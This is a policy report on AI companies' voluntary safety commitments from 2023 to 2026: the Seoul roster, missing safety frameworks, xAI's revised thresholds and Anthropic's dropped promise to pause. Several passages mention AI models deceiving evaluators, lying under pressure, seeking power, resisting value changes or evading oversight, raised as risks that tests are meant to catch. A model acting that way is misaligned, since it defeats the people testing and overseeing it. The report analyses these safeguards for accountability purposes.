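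Character.AI is a second developer that did not sign the commitments, and there is better evidence that it stopped training. On 2 August 2024 it announced that its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were returning to Google with some of the research team, and that Google would take a non-exclusive licence to its language models. It also said there that it would make more use of models built by others. That October its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that the company had stopped competing to build large language models because of the expense.

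### Stability AI and Scale AI

Stability AI joined the White House commitments in September 2023 but is not among the Seoul signatories. Its upheaval came in the same week as Inflection's. Forbes reported on 20 March 2024 that Robin Rombach and other researchers behind the Stable Diffusion image generators had resigned, and three days later the company announced that its founder, Emad Mostaque, had stepped down as chief executive. No buyer was involved. Rombach and several former colleagues founded a new company, Black Forest Labs, and released a competing image generator in August 2024.

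The evidence that Stability AI stopped training is weak, because it went on releasing models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out in June 2024, about two weeks before the company announced new investors and a new chief executive, and version 3.5 followed in October. The company seems to have abandoned general language models. The last one it promoted widely, in April 2024, had 12 billion parameters, which was small even then. An image generator isn't a general-purpose model, so on a strict reading Stability AI was never at the language frontier and had little frontier training to stop. It remains an ordinary signatory with a narrower business. Its new image models may be subject to the White House commitments, since the September text uses each company's own previous best as the benchmark.

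On 12 June 2025, Scale AI, another September 2023 signatory, announced an investment by Meta that valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Meta reportedly paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta and took a small number of employees with him. Within days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google, one of Scale's largest customers, was planning to end the relationship. In July, Scale cut about 14% of its staff.

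Scale, however, had no frontier training to stop. It sells labelled data and tests other companies' models, and its own best-known language model, made for the US military, was an adaptation of Meta's Llama. Scale would leave the commitments in substance only if Meta absorbed it, and a non-voting minority stake falls short of that. Scale did lose its neutrality, because a company half owned by one developer is in an awkward position when it handles confidential training data from that developer's rivals.

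### 01.AI and Magic

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, appears to have joined the Seoul commitments after it had reportedly begun to retreat from frontier training. In early January 2025 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Lee no longer intended to train the very largest models, and that much of the team that trained them would move to Alibaba. Lee denied that Alibaba was buying the company. He described the arrangement as a joint laboratory and said that 01.AI would concentrate on smaller, cheaper models and on applications. The British government added new names to its Seoul page on 7 February, but 01.AI may have agreed earlier, since a web page can lag behind a decision by months.

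In March 2025, 01.AI launched a platform for businesses that could run models from DeepSeek, a competitor. Together with Lee's own words and the reported loss of the training team, this is fairly strong evidence that the company had given up frontier training, though not all training. Like Inflection, 01.AI was on METR's list of signatories without a framework in December 2025.

Magic is a San Francisco company that builds models for writing software. The case that it stopped frontier training is much weaker. Its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 commits it to a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models score above 50% on a public coding benchmark, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve companies with published policies. On 29 August 2024, Magic announced $320 million in new funding, a model that could take in 100 million tokens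 at once, and plans for two supercomputers with Google Cloud.

Magic seems to have released no major model to the public since that announcement, and METR's entry for its policy shows no revision. But Magic has made no known statement about stopping, and no large company hired its founders away. It never released models regularly, and a start-up with that much money could train in private for a long time. Two years of silence is suspicious in this industry but isn't enough to record an exit with a date, so Magic should stay in the count as a signatory of unknown status.

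### Who answers for a model line after its team has moved

Safety commitments do not necessarily transfer with technology. The best argument that Microsoft inherited Inflection's commitments comes from the CMA's reasoning. If the team is the core of an AI business, Microsoft acquired that core, along with the right to use everything the team had made. White told Tech Brew that Microsoft could train very large models because it had licensed Inflection's code. He exaggerated, since Microsoft had trained large language models years before, but Inflection's know-how clearly did move to Microsoft.

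Inflection's promises didn't pass to Microsoft. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions successors, buyers or licensees, and each binds only the organisation listed, so far as it binds anyone. Ordinary company law wouldn't transfer the promises either. In the United States, a company that buys another outright usually takes on its obligations, but one that buys only assets usually doesn't, apart from exceptions such as a sale that is in effect a merger. Microsoft bought only a licence, and White stressed that there had been no acquisition. The CMA did find that the deal was a merger in substance, but only to decide whether British competition law applied.

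The answer for Inflection therefore depends on which part of the old business is in question.

| Part of the old business | Who controls it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | Inflection | Inflection |
| Inflection-2.5, as Inflection offers it | Inflection | Inflection |
| The copy of Inflection's technology licensed to Microsoft | Microsoft | Unclear; the texts assume that one company both builds and holds a model |
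| New models from the staff who moved | Microsoft | Microsoft, under its own commitments |

The unclear case matters less because Inflection's best model, by the company's own account, fell slightly short of GPT-4. The July 2023 scope clause therefore probably kept the model outside the commitments on testing, public reports and weight security, leaving little for Microsoft to inherit. With a stronger model, two companies could each hold a copy and reasonably argue that the other should publish the safety report.

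Responsibility for new models is easier to assign. Microsoft AI, the division that Suleyman runs, previewed its first large language model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Microsoft signed both the July 2023 and the Seoul commitments and has published a safety framework, so whatever it promised for such models applies to this one, regardless of its dealings with Inflection. Microsoft did not take on anything specific to Inflection's own safety policy unless the two companies agreed to that privately. The CMA left parts of the licence out of its published decision, so such a clause is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

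In the Adept and Character.AI deals, staff moved from companies that had made no commitments to Amazon and Google, which are on both rosters. The deals brought more researchers under the commitments without changing either roster. The four largest buyers and investors (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) had all signed in July 2023, so it is easy to assume that a company's commitments transfer with its staff.

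A company's safety commitments don't follow its researchers to a new employer. The researchers who left Stability AI for Black Forest Labs joined a company that had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and any 01.AI staff who moved to Alibaba would have done the same. Both groups could keep building the same kind of model without being covered by either set of commitments, while their former employers remained listed as signatories.

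## The Seoul roster and its new entrants, May 2024 to February 2025

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House rosters had consisted almost entirely of American companies, but the Seoul roster added developers from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, along with xAI, an American company that had joined neither White House round. Four more organisations joined in February 2025, and no signatory appears to have left.

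The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though the two are easy to confuse because the pledge is dated only one day later. In it, technology companies affirm the values of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Supporting the pledge did not put a company on the roster.

### What a Seoul signatory undertakes

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. The first is that signatories identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. The second is that they are accountable, which mostly means assigning named roles and enough resources to the work. The third is that they are open with outsiders, including governments. Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

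Most of the substance is in the first outcome, which lays down a procedure:

1. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take account of how well the safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross the line.
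3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security for its weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The company may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line.
5. If no safeguard can achieve that, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would let an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its testers find that its new model crosses that threshold without safeguards. The company adds filters and tests again, but persistent users still get the answers. Under the Seoul text, the company can't release the model or continue developing it unless it finds safeguards that work.

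The procedure's weak point is that the company makes nearly every judgement itself. It picks the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should take some input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including governments "as appropriate". Thresholds can be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people will use the model, but somebody should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one. The company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments, so it could comply by saying that they don't.

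The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a separate statement to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement. The countries had planned to discuss proposals in France, but the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, so the only thresholds were still those in each company's own document.

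Press coverage made the final promise sound a little stronger than it is. The Associated Press article *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit* described it as "pulling the plug" on systems whose extreme risks the companies can't control. The text clearly commits companies not to develop or deploy such a model. It is much less clear about models already in use, and it has no provision for models whose weights the public has already downloaded, which companies can't recall.

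### How this differs from the 2023 commitments

The introduction to the Seoul text lists all eight White House commitments in one sentence, in their original order, as "current best practices" that the signatories promise to follow. The wording is much shorter, so a company that joined only at Seoul accepted the headings without the detail that the White House had attached to each.

The Seoul text added a rule for responding to bad test results. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models and publish reports, but none of the eight commitments stated what a company had to do if a test went badly. A developer could have found a dangerous capability, described it as fully as was responsible, and released the model anyway. The July introduction mentioned a duty to make products safe before release, but it set no level of risk that would block a release. The Seoul text requires each company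 to choose that level in advance. It also sets a deadline, which the 2023 texts lack, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether a framework existed.

The Seoul commitments also changed the scope by including models that match the current leader, which closed part of the gap CNAS had complained about in 2023. For Cohere and IBM, however, the Seoul definition is narrower than the September 2023 White House definition, which uses each company's own previous best model as the threshold. A new Cohere model could therefore require testing and a public report under the White House commitments but fall outside the Seoul ones.

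By the strict definition, probably no more than a handful of the 16 companies had a frontier model in May 2024, but the governments evidently expected all of them to publish a framework. According to the UK government press release that announced the roster, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" if they haven't already. This makes it harder for a smaller developer to excuse a missing framework by saying its models are less capable.

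Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises were enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet provided that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

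### The sixteen names and where they came from

Nine of the original 16 companies had already joined the White House commitments, based on a comparison with the two 2023 groups listed by Akin Gump. The other seven had not joined any such commitments before.

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| On the White House roster since July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| On the White House roster since September 2023 | Cohere, IBM |
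| New at Seoul, May 2024 | G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Added in February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia (on the White House roster since September 2023) |

Every company that made the July 2023 commitments also joined the Seoul commitments, including Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months earlier. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman nevertheless said in the press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

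Six of the eight September companies did not join in May 2024: Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists all of them except Adobe as attendees at Bletchley, so lack of contact with the British government can't explain most of these absences. They may have stayed out because the Seoul text covers general-purpose models and they mostly sold something else, although that is arguably also true of Samsung, which is on the roster.

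The governments didn't explain how they had chosen the 16 companies, but attendance at the summit wasn't the criterion. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom as participants, but they never joined the roster. It doesn't list Inflection or Zhipu, which are both on the roster.

The companies' statements suggest that they didn't all understand the commitments the same way. OpenAI compared them with its existing Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for catastrophic risks. Aidan Gomez of Cohere praised the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted companies to concentrate on the risks "most likely to create problems". The Seoul thresholds are for severe risks, so a framework built around bias and data security would miss much of what the commitments are meant to address, though Gomez's view is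 defensible. Nick Clegg of Meta used his statement partly to promote Llama 3 and the free release of models.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, according to RTTNews' *Elon Musk's XAI Open Releases Grok-1 Architecture*. That month he also signed an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that he announced the company on 12 July with staff from DeepMind, Microsoft and other established laboratories.

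xAI's route to the Seoul roster seems to have run through Bletchley. On 2 November 2023, a small group of governments and developers met there to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies in the room: the seven July signatories of the White House commitments, plus Mistral and xAI. Cohere, IBM, Naver and Samsung were at the summit but not in that session. So the British government was already treating xAI as a leading developer when the company had no public model. It announced its first, Grok, the following day.

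xAI had made quick progress by the time of the Seoul summit. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company reported that its Grok-1 model had scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In March 2024 xAI let anyone download the weights of the base model, which had 314 billion parameters, and stated in xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) that it had trained the model from scratch. Grok-1.5 followed at the end of that month. It scored 50.6% on a test of competition mathematics, more than double Grok-1's 23.9%, though The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI still lags behind OpenAI and Anthropic* still placed the company behind both of those rivals. There is no doubt that xAI was doing frontier training when it signed, even if its best model was a little short of the frontier.

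xAI had published little about safety. In its Grok announcement, it promised to work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use" and named several research interests, such as using AI tools to help people check a model's answers. It also advertised in the announcement that Grok would answer questions that most other systems reject. xAI had not described any dangerous-capability tests or thresholds of the kind required by the Seoul commitments.

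Musk himself had said more at Bletchley, where he called for an independent "third-party referee" that could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm. James, in *AI summit wants to establish a third-party referee to spot risks*, quotes him telling reporters that governments had to "start with insight before you do oversight". The next day he told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that regulation would be annoying but that a referee was a good thing, according to Seal (2023) in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*. The Seoul text appoints no referee, so it was easier on xAI than Musk's own proposal would have been.

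Dan Hendrycks spoke for xAI in the Seoul press release. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He had advised xAI since its launch, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk is starting a new AI company*. He wrote that the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". That put him closer to Bengio than to most of the companies' representatives, although his views were not necessarily those of xAI's owner.

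### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. It moved faster than xAI, releasing its first model that September, when the company was about five months old. Anyone could download that model. In December it released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each word. Mistral Large followed in February 2024, but the company kept its weights private and sold access.

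Mistral Large was Mistral's strongest model when the company joined the Seoul commitments. The newsletter Ben's Bites grouped it with xAI's Grok-1.5 and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet as models almost at the level of the original GPT-4. xAI and Mistral were therefore in much the same position in May 2024. Each had trained its own large models and come close to matching GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

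The two companies differed on regulation. Mistral had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate the safety of products, and therefore the companies that put AI to a particular use, rather than the general models underneath. Mistral was also relaxed about safeguards in its own releases. It acknowledged that the instruction-tuned version of its first model had no moderation mechanism and invited other developers to help work out how to add guardrails.

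The Seoul commitments are hard to reconcile with Mensch's argument, because their thresholds apply to the model itself, whatever product uses it. Mistral may have changed its mind, or it may have found a voluntary text acceptable but not a law. Staying out would also have been awkward for the best-known French developer, since the next summit was in Paris. Mistral gave no explanation in the press release, where only it, Naver and Samsung signed without a statement.

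### The other five newcomers

**G42** is an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres and helped develop Jais, a family of Arabic and English language models. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 a month before the summit.

**The Technology Innovation Institute**, which makes the Falcon models, is also in Abu Dhabi and is a government-backed research body rather than a company. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, reaffirmed in her Seoul statement that it would release its language models openly, so any judgement about their risks has to be right before release.

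**Naver** runs South Korea's most popular search engine and trains HyperCLOVA X, a language model built mainly for Korean.

**Samsung Electronics**, which makes phones and memory chips, announced its Gauss models in November 2023. They were largely for its own staff and devices, so Samsung probably has the weakest claim among the newcomers to be a frontier developer. South Korea co-hosted the summit, which may explain why two Korean companies were on the roster.

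**Zhipu**, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the GLM models and now trades as Z.ai. It was the only Chinese signatory in May 2024. The US government placed it on an export blacklist in January 2025, but it stayed on the Seoul roster.

### The February 2025 additions and the update log

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added names to the roster. The log on the government's page records only "additional organisations", but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that they were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The technology ministry didn't respond to MLex's questions, so it isn't known when each company agreed or who approached whom.

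MiniMax was the only one of the four companies that was both new to these rosters and clearly still competing to build advanced models. It is a Shanghai developer of language models and character chatbots, with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. In January 2025 it released a large model that anyone could download. By then, 01.AI had reportedly begun to give up training the largest models, and Magic had released little to the public. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also trains models, including a 340-billion-parameter language model released in June 2024.

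The additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. They came just after the Chinese company DeepSeek caused Nvidia's share price to fall by releasing a free chatbot that rivalled the best American ones. The approaching summit is enough to explain the date, so the update was not necessarily a response to DeepSeek.

The commitments required a safety framework by the Paris summit, so, read literally, they gave the four newcomers a weekend to write one. Magic had already published a policy. The other three hadn't, so they were in breach almost as soon as they joined, unless the British government had privately agreed to a later date.

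The page's log showed no further changes as of 12 June 2026, and no removal or further addition has come to light since. GOV.UK lets editors make small corrections without logging them, so the log alone isn't conclusive, but METR's December 2025 count of 16 original signatories and four later ones matches it. The government never updated the original press release, so it omits the four later signatories.

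### Developers that never joined

DeepSeek is the most conspicuous company missing from the Seoul roster. The Hangzhou company released its second major language model two weeks before the summit, but few people outside the industry had heard of it, which may explain its absence at the time. By February 2025 it was well known and still hadn't joined. This doesn't show that DeepSeek objects to such commitments in general, because in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry body. METR's page on safety policies cites a Carnegie Endowment article on how closely these match the Seoul text.

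The absence of Alibaba and Tencent is harder to explain. Both attended Bletchley, and Tencent also attended the Seoul summit. Both have invested in MiniMax and Zhipu, which are on the roster, but an investor doesn't take on the commitments of the companies it backs. Baidu and ByteDance never joined either. Outside China, the German developer Aleph Alpha, the American company Databricks, and Adept attended Bletchley but didn't join. Apple joined the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones.

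Two prominent American start-ups launched after the first announcement. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company could have joined the commitments in February 2025 but did not. It had released no model by then and said it planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so a framework for deciding when to deploy would have had little immediate use. The promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control would still have been relevant. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched publicly on 18 February 2025, eleven days after the last change to the roster.

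## Signatories that stayed listed while their promises lapsed or changed

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Ten of the twenty met the deadline. Two more published one later in 2025, two published something narrower, and six don't appear to have published one. All twenty are still listed as signatories.

The table draws on METR's collection of published policies and on the companies' own documents. METR seems to list the policies in order of publication, and it lists ten before xAI's, whose first draft came out on the day the summit opened.

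| Signatory | First safety framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | By the deadline |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | By the deadline |
| Google | May 2024 | By the deadline |
| Magic | July 2024 | By the deadline |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | By the deadline |
| Meta | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| G42 | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Cohere | February 2025 | By the deadline |
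| Microsoft | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Amazon | February 2025 | By the deadline |
| Nvidia | Probably March 2025 | Late |
| xAI | Draft 10 February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | Late |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | Partial |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for AI on its devices only | Partial |
| 01.AI | None found by December 2025 | Missing |
| Inflection | None found by December 2025 | Missing |
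| MiniMax | None found by December 2025 | Missing |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None found by December 2025 | Missing |
| Mistral | None found by June 2026 | Missing |
| Zhipu | None found by June 2026 | Missing |

Nvidia's date is an inference. METR's web list from about March 2025 puts Nvidia among the companies without a framework, but a policy comparison METR published the same month (METR, 2025) includes a policy from Nvidia. The company had joined the roster only three days before the summit, so its delay is easy to forgive.

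Mistral had nine months' notice but seems to have published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked Mistral last and urged it to publish a full framework. It also found no published framework at Zhipu. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and its grades are matters of judgement, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a document. The missing frameworks are a clear lapse for Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu, which can't argue, as Inflection and 01.AI can, that they had given up frontier training by the deadline.

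### What the frameworks contain

Not every company that published a document on time included the thresholds and halting conditions that the Seoul text asked for. In December 2025 METR compared the twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, six of the twenty signatories, had all three. That count is generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not whether it was any good.

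Cohere had none of the three. Its framework focuses on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, consistent with what Aidan Gomez said at the time of the Seoul summit.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reached a similar view much earlier. Its press release of 19 February 2025, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the commitment, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group was evidently judging what the frameworks contained as well as when they were published.

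### xAI's draft, missed date and final version

xAI met the deadline in form only. The eight-page document that xAI (2025) released on 10 February carried the word "Draft" on every page and applied only to "future models not currently in development". It therefore didn't cover Grok 3, which the company released a week later. xAI planned to issue an updated version within three months.

The thresholds in the draft were placeholders. One proposed test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The draft gives its limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside reference scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language model of January 2025. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's results stayed within the limits, so with a 15% limit Grok would have had to do much worse on this test than models already on the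 market.

xAI's three-month deadline for a new version of its safety framework passed on 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that none had appeared, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI published the final framework on 20 August, six months after the draft.

Unlike the draft, the final version that xAI (2025) published applies to the models xAI actually offers, which is an important improvement. It also lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, where filters are meant to stop Grok from helping. But only two numerical limits remain. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. The document still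 includes the virology and hacking tests but sets no limits for them. It drops the draft's proposed measures of whether a model seeks power or resists changes to its values.

xAI also softened its plans for an emergency. In February it wrote that on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm it "would immediately notify" the police or other relevant agencies. By August it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted. Similarly, xAI "would" shut down a system that was making a catastrophe materially more likely, and now it "may".

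The honesty limit attracted the most criticism. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, and counts a contradiction as a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the test has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model that hides its own aims, since such a model would behave well when tested. It also noted that evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can stay under the 50% limit while rarely being honest. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and answered honestly 14% of the time.

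In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week after publishing the framework. The model scored 71.9% on MASK, above the framework's limit. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence that sets the threshold has no such exception, and Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater worry when it can take actions on a computer. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

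This is one of the clearest lapses by any Seoul signatory, because xAI chose the test, set the threshold and published both. The company has since replaced the framework at least twice. In a version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI. Another version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's panel, whose evidence predates the June version, complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

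### The 2023 pledges after the change of government

The White House commitments had no deadline. When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, his staff replaced the White House website, and the pages about the commitments moved to the National Archives with the rest of Biden's site. This happens at every change of administration and didn't change what the companies had promised. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day, but the companies' commitments predated the order and weren't part of it.

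In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic, one of the signatories, had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) emphasised the loss of the material on bias, which the 2023 signatories had promised to research. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

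Clark's reply rules out a formal exit. Anthropic had only stopped advertising the pledge, though this made it harder for outsiders to find the pledge and hold the company to it.

On its voluntary commitments page, updated on 23 July, Anthropic (2026) labels each safety practice with the pledges it relates to. The labels include the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct and several agreements on elections, child safety and terrorist content. The only White House commitments among them concern image-based sexual abuse. Anthropic describes much of what it promised in July 2023, including rewards for people who find flaws, reports with each new family of models, and controls on access to model weights, but doesn't connect these practices with the White House.

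### Whether the 2023 pledges are still in force

Under the duration clause, only regulation on similar issues ends the commitments, so they survive a change of president or the moving of a web page. The strongest candidate for such regulation is California's Senate Bill 53, a state law that xAI cites in its December 2025 framework. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

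SB 53 probably isn't enough to end the 2023 commitments. It overlaps with them on testing for catastrophic risks, but it has little to do with rewards for finding flaws, research on discrimination, or using AI against cancer and climate change. It also applies only to developers of the largest models, so nothing in it obviously replaces the promises that companies such as Palantir and Adobe made in September 2023. A company could argue that the law ended some of its commitments and left others in force, but the clause treats the commitments as a set.

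There is no equivalent federal law. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress overrode those laws, the main argument that the 2023 commitments have expired would weaken.

The commitments are probably still in force for all sixteen signatories, to the limited extent that they ever were. Few of the companies mention this, and Clark's statement of March 2025 seems to be the only direct one from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to another is the reported plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards authority that would work out how to carry out the 2023 promises. The plan would make little sense if the three companies thought the promises had lapsed.

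### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the safety frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023. The most important change came in version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026.

The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were a set of if-then rules. Anthropic defined a dangerous capability, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards that a model with this capability would need. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training the model and refuse to deploy it. Futurism called this the policy's core safety commitment.

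| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic stops training and doesn't deploy | No promise to stop while competitors carry on |
| Purpose of the safeguards or goals | Required safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels" | "Nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals |
| What other developers should do | Anthropic hoped for an industry consensus | Recommendations to the industry, separate from Anthropic's own goals |

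Anthropic's main reason, given in the new policy, was that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research (quoted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that he didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

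Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, but it hoped then that the industry would come to agree about the risks. By 2026 it had concluded that this hadn't happened. That is a fair reason to revise a plan, but it means the original promise depended on other companies in a way its wording didn't reveal. Anyone who took the promise as unconditional was relying on more than Anthropic was willing to deliver.

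Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown, so the people running the tests had a strong incentive to find that the model was still below it. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

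His argument is the more interesting of the two because it would apply even if Anthropic had no serious competitors. It counts against any burdensome rule that a company both writes and judges for itself, including the Seoul commitments. Gallagher would rather take the judging away from the company than remove the rule, and suggests a system like American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

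The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* focused on the effect on competitors, describing a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost of keeping them. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but still gave the company its highest overall grade, a C+.

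Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, with outside review, on the risks of its systems and its decisions about whether to continue development and deployment. These reports should give the public more information than a promise about a situation that might never arise. However, Anthropic now decides each time whether to continue, so outsiders can't point to a rule that it has broken.

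California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Because the promise to pause wasn't in the compliance framework, Anthropic could drop it two months later.

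### Comparison with the Seoul promise

Anthropic is still a Seoul signatory, and its July 2026 page lists the Seoul commitments beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two are hard to reconcile because the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose competitors continue to do so.

AGORA's copy of the commitments allows signatories' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to change over time if they publish their reasons. This is Anthropic's best defence, because the promise to stop is in one of those paragraphs and Anthropic did publish its reasons. But this reading would let a signatory abandon any commitment in the text by publishing an explanation. It is more natural to read "approaches" as the methods a company uses, such as its choice of tests and thresholds, and to treat the promise to stop as fixed.

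On the second reading, Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy but would break the Seoul commitment if it kept developing a model after finding that the model's risks exceeded its thresholds. There's no public evidence that it has done so, and it could also avoid a breach by raising its thresholds. On the evidence so far, the February revision is a lapse but not a proven breach of the Seoul text.

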